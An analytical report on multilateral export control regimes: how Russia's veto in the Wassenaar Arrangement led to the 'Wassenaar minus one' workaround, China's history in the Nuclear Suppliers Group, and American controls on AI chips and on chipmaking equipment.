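Most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement regard Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 as a breach of the Arrangement's principles, according to de Salazar Serantes. Russia nevertheless kept its seat and its vote. It has since used the consensus rule to keep new items off the control list, and at least one applicant accuses it of keeping out new members too. Many of the other members have responded by writing the controls that every member except Russia accepts into their own laws, a policy that lawyers and officials call "Wassenaar minus one".

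### What Russia has blocked

Members don't publish the proposals they fail to agree on, so outsiders have to infer them from the controls governments later adopted without Russia. SIPRI reports that several major proposals have failed since 2022, and that members had used the Arrangement to discuss controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). Governments then adopted these controls nationally or through the EU, according to SIPRI.

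WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) summarises a research briefing for the European Parliament, which found that the EU's list update of September 2025 included technologies that Russia had blocked. The new categories were quantum computers, equipment for making and testing chips, advanced computing chips, heat-resistant coatings, 3D printers and peptide synthesisers, which build short chains of amino acids. Russia may not have vetoed all of these, because the update also included changes that the clubs had agreed in 2024. The peptide synthesisers could well have come from the Australia Group, where Russia has no vote.

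*Technical Proposals*, an unsigned annex on a Latvian government website, sets out about twenty controls to add to the EU list, using Wassenaar's numbering. It does not mention Russia, but it closely matches what the EU adopted. One entry covers AI chips with a processing performance score of 6,000 or more. The score is the chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on, so a chip that performs 750 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers would just reach the threshold.

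Under the annex, a quantum computer with 34 qubits, its basic units, needs a licence only if its error rate is no more than one in 10,000. That threshold rises with the number of qubits, and a machine with 2,000 or more needs a licence whatever its error rate. The annex also covers lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon to make chips, if they can print features of 45 nanometres or less and align one layer with the next to within 1.5 nanometres. It covers many of the machines that deposit and etch the layers too.

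Montenegro, a NATO member that has been trying to join for about ten years, openly blames Russia for blocking its membership. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), a republished Radio Free Europe report, quotes a Montenegrin government document that says the country has met all the conditions but Russia has been obstructing new admissions "for some time". The Russian embassy did not respond to questions. Albania is also waiting, and the European Commission reported that one participating country, which it did not name, had blocked its accession. The Arrangement has admitted nobody since India in 2017. Montenegro's wait began well before 2022, so the war can't explain all of it.

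The public knows Russia's reasons mainly from second-hand accounts. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Russia wants to maintain its international status, to "ensure that the WA is not directed against it", and to veto proposals that could "harm its economic or security interests". The second aim echoes a promise in the Arrangement's founding text.

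The vetoes' economic benefit to Russia is less obvious, because the United States and 37 other countries already restrict exports to it. One possible benefit is that a veto also keeps the item off the lists of countries that copy Wassenaar's, which may leave Russia with more places to buy it.

### What still passes

The chair of each yearly plenary publishes a statement of what members agreed. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) covers the first year of the war, and the 2023, 2024 and 2025 statements take the same form.

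| Year | New controls | Examples of other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Supersonic flight technology; a type of motor for submarines | Updated controls on high-performance computers and some lasers |
| 2023 | Equipment for producing certain electronic components | Updated controls on high-performance electronics; clarified entries on sonar and encryption |
| 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft; technology for making metal powders for advanced 3D printing | Clarified entries on directed-energy weapons and coated wafers for chipmaking |
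| 2025 | None mentioned | Updated entries on lasers and cameras; removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights |

The Arrangement therefore still functions. Russia has agreed to some new controls, including a few related to computing and electronics, and in 2025 it agreed to remove items that members no longer considered militarily significant. Members have also continued to exchange information on arms transfers and update their advice to exporters. In August 2026 Molnár, the head of the secretariat, told a conference on the arms trade that members still updated the lists every year and that the Arrangement held regular discussions with 45 non-member countries (*General Debate Statement*, 2026).

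The chairs' statements record only agreements, so they make the Arrangement appear to work better than it does. The European Commission, explaining its 2025 list update, attributed the small number of changes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour. SIPRI's yearbook chapter for 2025, *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, describes the updates as incremental. The items that passed were also narrower than those that failed. For example, members could agree on metal powders for 3D printers, but controls on the printers themselves had to go into national and EU law. The 2025 statement lists no new controls, which may be a sign of further decline, though a single year is weak evidence.

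Members were due to hold their next plenary in Vienna in December 2026, the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary year. The plenary's outcome was not public by 5 December.

### From Vienna to national law

The workaround begins inside the Arrangement. Quantum computers need special refrigerators, and *Technical Proposals* includes an entry for those that can provide a certain cooling power at a tenth of a degree above absolute zero for more than 48 hours. A control like this could take the following route:

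1. Specialists from the member governments meet in Vienna, discuss which refrigerators matter and work out a definition. Russia, as a member, can take part.
2. The other governments are ready to accept the text, but Russia objects, so the refrigerator stays off the common list.
3. One government, say France, puts the same text into its own law. French makers now need a licence to export the refrigerator, while makers in other member countries don't.
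4. Other governments copy the text when their own procedures allow.
5. Governments that have adopted the control make it easier to trade the refrigerator with each other.

Nobody has to found an organisation or sign anything. CSIS lists the national measures that governments took in 2024:

| Date in 2024 | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | France | Controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors |
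| 11 March | Britain | Controls on quantum computing, semiconductors and additive manufacturing |
| 19 June | Canada | Controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors |
| 1 July | Italy | A national list with stricter controls on semiconductors and quantum technologies |
| 1 August | Spain | Stricter rules on dual-use technologies |
| 14 August | Australia | An updated national list |
| 6 September | United States | Controls on quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, a new type of transistor and additive manufacturing |
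| 7 September | Netherlands | Wider controls on advanced chipmaking equipment |
| 8 September | Japan | Controls on semiconductors, quantum computing and scanning electron microscopes |
| 15 September | Finland | A new export control act |
| 3 October | Norway | Controls on "critical goods and technologies" |

Several of these measures cover the same technologies, and the American, Dutch and Japanese ones came within three days of each other, which suggests that the three governments coordinated them. The texts were not all the same, however, and Finland's measure was a new law. The phrase "minus one" overstates the extent of the agreement, because India, South Korea, Switzerland and Turkey are members of the Arrangement but are not on the list, though some may have acted later.

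The American rule of September 2024 required licences to export 24 technologies, but it made an exception for exports to countries with equivalent controls. This gave other governments a reason to adopt such controls. An American company could sell a controlled item to a buyer in one of these countries without an individual licence, presumably because that country's government would control any further export. Fortnam (2024), in *Commerce levies controls on quantum, semiconductor tech, with new exception for partners*, called the exception novel.

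Eleven countries had adopted or announced similar controls and qualified for the exception: Japan, Australia and nine in Europe. Not all qualified for every technology, because the American government compared each country's rules item by item. A country that wanted easier access to a particular technology had to control it. In this respect the exception resembles the bargain of the 1990s, when governments hoped that joining Wassenaar would improve their access to Western goods. Unlike in that bargain, Washington can withdraw the benefit without asking other members.

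### The EU finds a legal basis

National controls work poorly in the European Union because goods move freely between member states. If France requires a licence for a refrigerator and a neighbouring country doesn't, a trader can move it across the border and export it from there. The EU's trade commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, raised this problem in 2024 and called for "one set of uniform EU controls". In May of that year, EU ministers committed to finding a way to put the controls Russia had blocked into EU law, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024).

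According to the Commission, the EU could not legally adopt uniform controls independently of the international clubs, except on surveillance technology. Wassenaar's members are individual countries, not the EU. But Article 17(1) of the EU's dual-use regulation allowed the Commission to amend the common list to match commitments that member states "have accepted as members of" the clubs. Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* explains that a Commission white paper of January 2024 had already identified this article as a possible route.

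On 23 May 2025 the EU governments told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The Commission based *Commission Delegated Regulation of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) on these commitments. It acknowledges in its explanation that the Arrangement had not yet added some of the items to its list. Parliament and the governments had two months to object. The Commission published the update on 14 November, and it took effect the next day. According to a Financial Times report cited by Holland High Tech, this was the first time since the invasion that the Commission had acted without international consensus.

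The argument depends on distinguishing what a state accepts as a member from what the club adopts. According to Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the Commission treats the new controls as commitments that EU states had accepted as Wassenaar participants. The wording of Article 17(1) allows this reading. An exporter who lost a sale could still object that no state accepted a commitment as a member if the club has not adopted it. This objection would be strongest for Cyprus, the only EU country that does not belong to Wassenaar.

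This route also gives each EU government something close to a veto. The Commission relied on acceptance by all 27, so a single refusal would at least have weakened its case. Their acceptance indicates that Russia was not simply being blamed for European reluctance, since 26 of Wassenaar's 42 members had said by May 2025 that they accepted these controls.

The Commission repeated the procedure in 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), on 14 September it announced an update that combined the clubs' 2025 decisions with further commitments that EU governments had accepted within Wassenaar. The additions included equipment for inspecting the masks used in the most advanced chipmaking, machines for cleaning single wafers, and some advanced computing chips. The Commission published the final text on 19 November and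 it took effect the next day, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide for exporters by the software company AEB.

This began as an exception but now looks like a yearly routine. In its July 2026 *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, the Commission argued for keeping its power to amend the list for another five years and said it had used that power for Wassenaar commitments, among other things.

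### Expel Russia, replace the club or work around it

Of the three ways CSIS considers for dealing with the vetoes, expelling Russia would be the most direct, but Russia could veto its own expulsion. The other members could in theory ignore Russia's vote. That would break the consensus rule that protects each of them, and governments that feared being next might leave, which CSIS calls a "minus several" outcome. CSIS found few precedents in other organisations. One was in 2016, when the South American trade bloc Mercosur suspended Venezuela indefinitely.

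The other members could instead found a new club without Russia. This would solve the veto problem at once, but many countries' laws rely on Wassenaar's dual-use list, and dissolving the Arrangement could undermine those laws. European governments also worry that Washington would aim the new club at China and put their trade there at risk. Two Swedish trade associations want the EU to set up its own export control regime, while VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 engineering companies, would rather Wassenaar's members adopted the controls they have discussed, whether or not Russia agrees. SIPRI observes that proposals for replacement clubs have won little support, and takes this as a sign that governments still value the existing ones.

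The remaining option is to coordinate controls outside the Arrangement, as governments are now doing. This requires neither Russia's consent nor a new organisation, and a government can adopt one control without accepting the rest. Its weakness is that participants have made no commitments, so it depends heavily on the continued interest of the United States, the largest participant. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced their contact with foreign governments. If American specialists don't attend the meetings, other governments lose much of the expertise behind the control texts they copy.

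CSIS also warns that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict controls, while nearly 150 have weak oversight. This seriously limits the workaround, but expelling Russia or founding a new club would not solve the problem.

For now, working around Russia seems the best of the three options. It also gives the other members a reason to keep the Arrangement going, because they still use it to draft the controls that Russia then vetoes.

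### Does Russia use the club for intelligence?

Critics also suspect Russia of using members' shared information for intelligence purposes, but the public evidence is thin. A European Parliament document of November 2023, quoted in the report on Montenegro, states that the United States had reservations about Russia's compliance with the Arrangement because of its cyber attacks and its attempts to acquire sensitive technology. Those are reasons to distrust Russia, but they do not show that it misused information it received as a member. The closest precedent is Lelyveld's report from the 1990s that Moscow wanted to treat other members' denial notifications as sales leads, which is a commercial use rather than an intelligence one.

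Russia certainly has the opportunity to learn from other members' denial notifications. It receives no notices about its own refused purchases, but much of its supply now comes through third countries. The European Parliament briefing names intermediaries in China, Hong Kong, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, among others. If Germany refused to sell a sensitive item to a company in Kazakhstan because it suspected the company was buying for Russia, Russia would learn from Germany's denial notification that this supplier had attracted attention.

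A careful government could leave its suspicions out of a report or not report at all, and the members' record suggests that many would. It is not publicly known how often either happens. Russia may also benefit from the technical discussions, which show it what other members think is worth controlling. CSIS estimates that adding a technology to the list can take up to three years, which would give Russia time to buy the goods before they are controlled.

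### The cost in delay and confusion

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the delay that the vetoes caused, but it can be estimated roughly from the EU's dates. The EU usually takes about eleven months to turn a Wassenaar decision into law. Members met on 30 November 2023, for example. The European Commission's *2024 Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* (2024) included that year's decisions, and the Commission published them in final form in November 2024. The controls that France adopted in February 2024 were presumably ready, or nearly so, by the 2023 meeting. If Russia had accepted them there, they would have applied across the EU from about November 2024. They applied from November 2025 instead, a delay of one year. For any text that was ready by the 2022 meeting, the delay was closer to two years.

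The vetoes may not have delayed controls in countries that acted early. France's controls came into force about nine months before the EU updated its law to include what the clubs had agreed in 2023. Governments can move faster when they don't wait for consensus, and the Arrangement is slow even without a veto.

The effect on countries outside the Arrangement is harder to judge. Singapore and Taiwan closely follow the EU's list, so its 2025 and 2026 updates may bring the blocked items into their laws anyway. Israel applies Wassenaar's own list, which still lacks them.

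The national lists also differ. More than half of EU countries have controls beyond the common list. The Commission has warned of an "incoherent patchwork" that lets traders choose the most convenient country to export from. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU says smaller companies struggle with conflicting national rules.

The EU's updates have reduced these differences but not ended them. Britain planned to bring in similar entries on 16 December 2025, a month after the EU, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025). In July 2026 the Commission was still publishing a compilation of member states' separate national lists, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reported. EU law allows one member state to use another's list to require a licence for the same item, but doesn't oblige it to.

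A club provides more than a matching list. Wassenaar's reporting rules, for example, apply only to items on its own list. If France refuses to sell a quantum computer that only national or EU law controls, it doesn't have to notify the Arrangement. It can tell its partners privately, but India and South Korea, which are also members and could be asked to supply the same buyer, may never hear of the refusal.

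## The Nuclear Suppliers Group: Moscow inside from the start, China from 2004

Moscow has also had a veto in the Nuclear Suppliers Group since the group first met in 1975. Six of the seven founders (the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and West Germany) belonged to COCOM. The seventh was the Soviet Union, COCOM's main target. They could work together because they all wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. China joined in 2004, after years of bringing its export rules into line, and later sold Pakistan two reactors that other members thought it had promised not to sell.

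### Why Washington invited Moscow

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. It had made the plutonium in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States. Canada had agreed to supply the reactor before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) existed, and had not required safeguards. These are the checks, based on inspections and records, that the agency uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

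In August 1974 the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, decided to bring the main nuclear suppliers together, starting with approaches to Moscow and Paris. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) contains the records. Kissinger told his staff that no new nuclear country would threaten the United States "before it threatens fifty other countries", and that other governments should therefore share the work.

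His advisers assumed that the Soviet Union should take part. It did not yet export much nuclear equipment, but it could, and it had sponsored the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 with the United States. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards. The advisers were mainly unsure whether Moscow would mind being the only communist government among American allies, so they planned to say that Soviet allies could join later. By December the Soviet Union had agreed to attend, but France had not answered. East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia joined in 1976.

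An American policy paper of July 1974 argued for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons because more nuclear states would make nuclear war more likely, and because a country with its own bomb would feel more independent, which would reduce American influence. Moscow presumably also worried about losing influence over its own allies. Ford adds that both superpowers gained militarily by making it harder for new competitors to emerge.

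Having Moscow in the group cost the Western members little, because COCOM kept its separate embargo on nuclear goods for the Soviet bloc.

### A veto for France

France was much harder to recruit. It had not signed the treaty, it preferred to judge each nuclear sale separately, and it feared that other countries would see the group as a cartel. French officials also said they did not want a COCOM for nuclear technology, according to records from British archives cited in *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025). West Germany would not join without France.

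The Nuclear Suppliers Group's consensus rule was a concession to France, an American ally. In April 1975 Kissinger assured France in writing that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not affect contracts already signed, and that its meetings would be confidential.

Canada wanted suppliers to insist on full-scope safeguards, which cover every nuclear facility in the buyer's country, not just the goods sold. In 1975 British officials believed that four of the seven governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group supported this and that two more would accept it if France did. France refused, and the group did not adopt the requirement. By 1977 France also opposed further meetings. The Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany wanted to continue, but the Carter administration had turned to other ways of limiting the spread of plutonium production, and the full group did not meet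 again until 1991.

During those years Pakistan bought much of the equipment for its bomb programme in Europe. As early as 1976 Britain learned that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, electrical devices that can drive the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. Inverters also have many industrial uses, and the group had no dual-use list. British officials had to approach other supplier governments one by one. Stewart thinks regular meetings would probably have helped, though France could have blocked a dual-use list too.

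The Soviet Union was not the member that kept the group's rules weak, but Cold War rivalry limited what other members would discuss in front of it. Britain did not ask the Soviet Union to withhold inverters, partly because it feared Moscow would exploit the request politically. American officials hesitated to invite Brazil because they did not want the Soviets to hear their discussions with it.

### What the guidelines ask of a supplier

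The group published its guidelines in 1978. They apply to exports on its "trigger list", so called because selling an item on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. The list includes reactors, nuclear fuel and equipment for enriching uranium. Before exporting such an item to a country without nuclear weapons, a supplier should:

- get the buyer's government to promise that it will not use the item to make a nuclear explosive;
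- make sure that IAEA safeguards will apply to it;
- make sure that the buyer will protect it physically;
- get assurances about any later transfer to another country;
- show restraint if the item could help the buyer enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel.

These are conditions for trade, whereas COCOM was meant to prevent it. A country that wanted electricity and would accept inspections could still buy a reactor.

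Members strengthened the rules in 1992, after inspectors had discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme and France had decided to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They agreed to require full-scope safeguards for significant new exports to any country outside the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises. The requirement therefore covers India, Israel and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons but have not signed the treaty. Members also adopted a control list for dual-use goods, began meeting annually and agreed to notify each other when they denied an export.

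The 1992 agreement let suppliers honour existing contracts, though it presumed they would bring these into line as soon as possible. China later relied on this exception.

### China changes its laws first

China joined the IAEA in 1984 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. For a long time it controlled sensitive exports through unpublished rules and instructions to state companies. These controls became less effective as market reforms gave companies more freedom.

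Cupitt and Murayama (1999), in *Export Controls in the People's Republic of China 1998*, describe a dispute over a Chinese company's sale to Pakistan of ring magnets, which can serve as centrifuge parts. Chinese officials said Beijing had neither ordered nor approved the sale. American officials accepted this explanation, but it strengthened their argument that China needed effective controls on its companies.

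The United States could also offer nuclear cooperation. The two countries had signed an agreement in 1985, but it could not take effect until an American president certified to Congress that China met certain conditions, and no president had been willing to do so. The Clinton administration made better nuclear export controls a requirement for certification. In May 1996 China promised not to assist nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards, and in September 1997 it issued regulations on nuclear exports. The following month it pledged to end nuclear cooperation with Iran. Clinton signed the certification in January 1998, and in June China issued rules for dual-use nuclear goods.

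China applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group on 26 January 2004. By then its control lists were similar to the group's, according to Kerr and Boese's *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups*. American officials called the application a positive step but worried about enforcement. One had told Congress the previous July that China sometimes seemed to allow sensitive transfers deliberately. The members nevertheless admitted China at their Gothenburg meeting in May. A Chinese official said that China's accession "contributes tremendously to the international non-proliferation effort", according to The Himalayan Times' *China joins nuclear suppliers' group* (2004).

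### The missile club says no

China tried to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in the same year. It had followed much the same course as with nuclear goods:

| Step | Nuclear goods | Missile goods |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of restraint | May 1996 | November 2000 |
| Published export rules | 1997 and 1998 | August 2002 |
| Application to the club | January 2004 | July 2004 |
| Result | Admitted, May 2004 | No agreement, October 2004 |

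In 2000, China promised not to help any country develop missiles able to carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometres, the range and weight in the Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines. Less than a year later, the United States imposed sanctions after a Chinese company transferred missile technology to Pakistan, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). The United States sanctioned the arms maker NORINCO in 2003, and eight more Chinese companies in the weeks before the regime's members met in Seoul in October 2004.

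At that meeting the members could not agree to admit China. "They're not there yet," an American official said in Arms Control Today's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* (2004). The members did not take up the question in 2005. Russia and Britain were more open to China's bid, according to the Arms Control Association, but admission required consensus. More than twenty years later, the application is formally still under review.

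Supporters of admission argued that it would reinforce China's progress and prevent backsliding. The Arms Control Association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* made this argument and also noted that membership could let China take part in cooperative projects with other members. That prospect may have made some governments more cautious, because satellite launch technology can also improve missiles. China was already an established nuclear power, so a seat in the Nuclear Suppliers Group was less likely to add to its arsenal.

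China also held talks with the Wassenaar Arrangement in the 2000s but never joined. A study published by the UK government still includes both clubs, along with the Australia Group, among those that other governments might persuade China to support.

### Two more reactors at Chashma

Pakistan does not accept full-scope safeguards, so the 1992 rule normally bars members from selling it reactors. But China had signed contracts to build two at Chashma, in Pakistan's Punjab province, before it joined. In *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG*, Hibbs (2011) cites people present when members admitted China, who recalled that China had listed its remaining deliveries to Pakistan and said it did not intend to sell any more reactors after the first two. In 1995, Russia had given Washington a similar list of its remaining arms deliveries to Iran.

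In March 2010 Hibbs visited a trade exhibition in Beijing, where a subsidiary of China's state nuclear company displayed a list of its construction projects. The list included two more reactors at Chashma. When members asked about them in June, Chinese officials said only that all exports would follow the guidelines. Many members took this to mean that China considered the reactors part of its old cooperation agreement with Pakistan.

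American officials disagreed. A State Department spokesman told The Washington Times (2010) that the new reactors appeared to go beyond what members had accepted when China joined. If so, members would have to approve an exception by consensus. Reuters' *Atomic body should address China-Pakistan deal* (2010) reported that in September China confirmed its plans and indicated that it might see no need to ask for one.

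The group could not stop the sale because, according to the Indian think tank IDSA, its members could not agree on whether the old agreement covered the new reactors. If China had requested an exception, a single objection would have defeated it. But China said it didn't need an exception, so its critics would have needed a consensus against the sale, and China itself could block that consensus.

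The account of China's promise in 2004 depends on the memories of people who attended a confidential meeting, but the American reaction is consistent with it. Even without that account, China's argument looks weak, because if a general cooperation agreement could cover any reactor the two countries later chose to add, the exception for existing contracts would have no clear limit.

China's supply of reactors to Pakistan mainly weakened the rule that a country must open all its nuclear facilities to inspection before it can buy a reactor. The direct danger was smaller because, as China pointed out, the reactors were under IAEA supervision, so inspectors could check whether Pakistan was using them for weapons.

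Others had weakened that rule before China did. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India, which did not accept full-scope safeguards either. China went along but said it favoured "non-discrimination", and Pakistan began to demand the same treatment. Russia had also worried other members in 1994 by supplying India with a reactor and enriched uranium. Although the United States, importantly, obtained its exemption openly and by consensus, all three powers wanted an exception for a country that mattered to them.

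### India's blocked bid

The exemption let India buy nuclear goods but did not make it a member. India TV reported that China lobbied against India's application at the group's 2016 meeting in Seoul because India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China was supplying reactors to Pakistan, which had not signed the treaty either.

Chinese officials could reply that selling to a country is different from giving it a vote. Some other members were also reluctant. Hibbs wrote in 2011 that many members were unwilling to admit India, more than had resisted the 2008 exemption. China's objection was enough to keep India out in 2016, but India might not have been admitted even if China had dropped it.

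Apart from any concern about the treaty, China had a strategic reason to object to India's membership. As a member, India could have vetoed Pakistan's admission and any exception that China later requested for Pakistan.

### Did membership change China's conduct?

In 1997 China belonged to none of the four export control clubs. In *Engaging China in the international export control process*, a RAND briefing for the US defence secretary's office, Goldman and Pollack (1997) set out ways for American policy to increase China's participation in controlling transfers of destabilising technology. They wrote that party leaders, the army, ministries and a defence industry commission, each with its own companies, all influenced Chinese decisions, as did personal and family connections.

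If they hoped that China would take part more fully, that largely happened over the next seven years. China published rules, adopted international control lists and joined one club. In *Chasing the Dragon*, a later RAND study, Medeiros (2005) credits international pressure, mainly American, with an important role. China's leaders had also begun to see that being known for supplying weapons technology was harming the country's image.

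The obstacles that Goldman and Pollack described were more persistent. Medeiros found that trade officials seemed unwilling to investigate large state-owned companies and often acted only after foreign governments gave them intelligence. The commerce ministry had no computerised database of its licensing decisions. By April 2005 China had publicly penalised exporters in only two cases. It had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group less than a year earlier, so these findings describe its export controls around the time it was admitted and are too early to measure the effects of membership.

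The order of events suggests that China's main legal changes did not depend on membership. China issued its nuclear rules six or seven years before it joined the group, and their immediate cause was a bilateral agreement with the United States. It also issued missile rules that closely followed those of a club that then turned it down. The prospect of joining may have encouraged both sets of rules, especially the later missile ones, but the agreement with the United States was a more obvious reward for the nuclear rules.

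Membership added one important obligation. China had previously required safeguards only on the facilities it supplied or assisted, while the group required them on every facility in the buyer's country. Most countries already accept this under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the new obligation mattered mainly for China's exports to Pakistan. China failed to meet it there, at least as the United States and several other members understood the rule.

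Membership may have restrained China for a few years. China concluded the general agreement for the two later reactors in 2009, the year after India received its exemption. Hibbs thinks the Indian deal changed the two countries' calculations. The dates fit this explanation, but they would also fit a plan China had always meant to carry out once the first two reactors were well advanced.

If China had stayed outside, it could have sold the reactors without explaining itself to anyone. As a member it had to defend the sale, and other governments could hold it to what it had said in 2004. But it also gained a vote, which protected the sale from a ruling by the group and helped keep India out.

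The Nuclear Suppliers Group is therefore good evidence that rivals can belong to the same club when it is aimed at third countries, which is why Ford still considers the nuclear clubs viable. But members who agreed in general that nuclear weapons should not spread could still disagree about a sale to a country that one of them wanted to support.

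## AI chip controls that leave China outside

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips, and the machines for making them, out of China. As under COCOM, China is the target and has no say in the rules. But there is no committee, and no government has to refuse a sale because another has refused it. China faces American rules that apply inside foreign factories, Dutch and Japanese licensing of chipmaking equipment, and any other measures Washington can get other governments to take. EU countries have also put AI chips on their common list as part of Wassenaar minus one, but each still decides its own licences.

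### American law in a Taiwanese factory

Washington can manage without a committee mainly because of the foreign direct product rule. The rule extends American export law to goods made abroad if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The goods need not contain American parts or ever enter the United States.

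Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs a powerful AI chip and orders it from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's most advanced chips. The designers probably used American software, and TSMC's plant uses American machines to deposit and etch the chip's layers, so the chip counts as a direct product of American technology. If it is fast enough to be on the American control list, TSMC needs a licence from the US Commerce Department to send it to China. If TSMC shipped the chip without a licence, Washington could cut TSMC off from the American machines, software and spare parts that no advanced plant could run for long without.

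The rule dates from 1959 but became important in 2020, when the United States used a new version to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese electronics company Huawei. Another version, covering advanced computing chips in general, followed in October 2022. American officials kept its worldwide reach when they revised the chip rules in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

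Europeans successfully resisted a similar American claim in 1982, over the Soviet gas pipeline. The chip rule has lasted much longer, probably because foreign chipmakers depend so heavily on American machines. They also lose sales to only one country, whereas the pipeline was going to supply Western Europe with gas.

In COCOM, every member could block every other member's exceptions. The foreign direct product rule gives the United States something like a veto over Taiwanese and South Korean sales, without giving either country a veto over American sales.

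### Four years of moving thresholds

The October 2022 rules covered chips that had a processing performance score of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The performance score was calculated in the same way as the one on the EU list. The rules therefore covered the A100, a leading model from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips.

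Nvidia cut the chip-to-chip data exchange speed to 400 gigabytes per second and legally sold the modified chip in China as the A800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test for exchange speed and added one for performance relative to the chip's area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculated far more slowly but had plenty of fast memory, which made it useful for running already trained models. The department began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 and said in July that it would grant them.

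A measurable threshold is easy to enforce, but manufacturers can also see exactly what they may still sell. COCOM's computer limits were a problem because they stayed the same for eight years, whereas Washington can change a chip threshold whenever it likes.

The United States has also changed which countries it restricts. In the last days of the Biden administration, in January 2025, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Industry and several allies protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally withdraw most of the rule until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's lawyers see a steady long-term tightening that has come "in fits and starts".

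### Machines from the Netherlands and Japan

American companies make many kinds of chipmaking equipment but not the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the type that uses extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has never let it deliver one to China. ASML and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon make an older type that uses deep ultraviolet light. A chipmaker can print finer patterns with the best of these machines by exposing the same layer several times. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, used this method to make a fairly advanced phone chip for Huawei in 2023.

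In January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed with the United States to restrict more of this equipment, but none of the three published the agreement. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for more advanced deep ultraviolet machines in September. Both countries widened their controls in September 2024, within days of the United States widening its own. Neither country's regulations name China as the target.

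The three governments have therefore coordinated on equipment much as COCOM's members did on their lists, but more privately and with no procedure for disputes. In December 2024 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to some foreign chipmaking equipment, but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries whose controls it considered adequate. This gave governments a further reason to run their own controls, since doing so could keep American officials out of their licensing.

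Chinese chipmakers can still buy less advanced lithography machines and pay for repairs to those they have. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue. These sales matter beyond their price because a lithography machine, unlike an AI chip, can produce more chips for many years. China can benefit from the machines without copying them, as the Soviet Union did with the milling machines in Leningrad.

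### Renting chips instead of buying them

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips could often rent them abroad. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Commerce Department decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips lawfully and let a Chinese AI company train its models on them.

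The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November, narrows this opening. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule treats a company as based where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese.

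"Large" means a combined processing performance score above 12 million. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so a Chinese customer could rent about 760 of them before the rule applied. Chips at different sites count together if the operator runs them as a single system.

The owner or operator of a data centre also needs a licence if it takes on a large Chinese customer after the original sale. Owners and operators that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". The bureau decides applications case by case, so this is not a complete ban. It also exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, which it does not consider a comparable threat.

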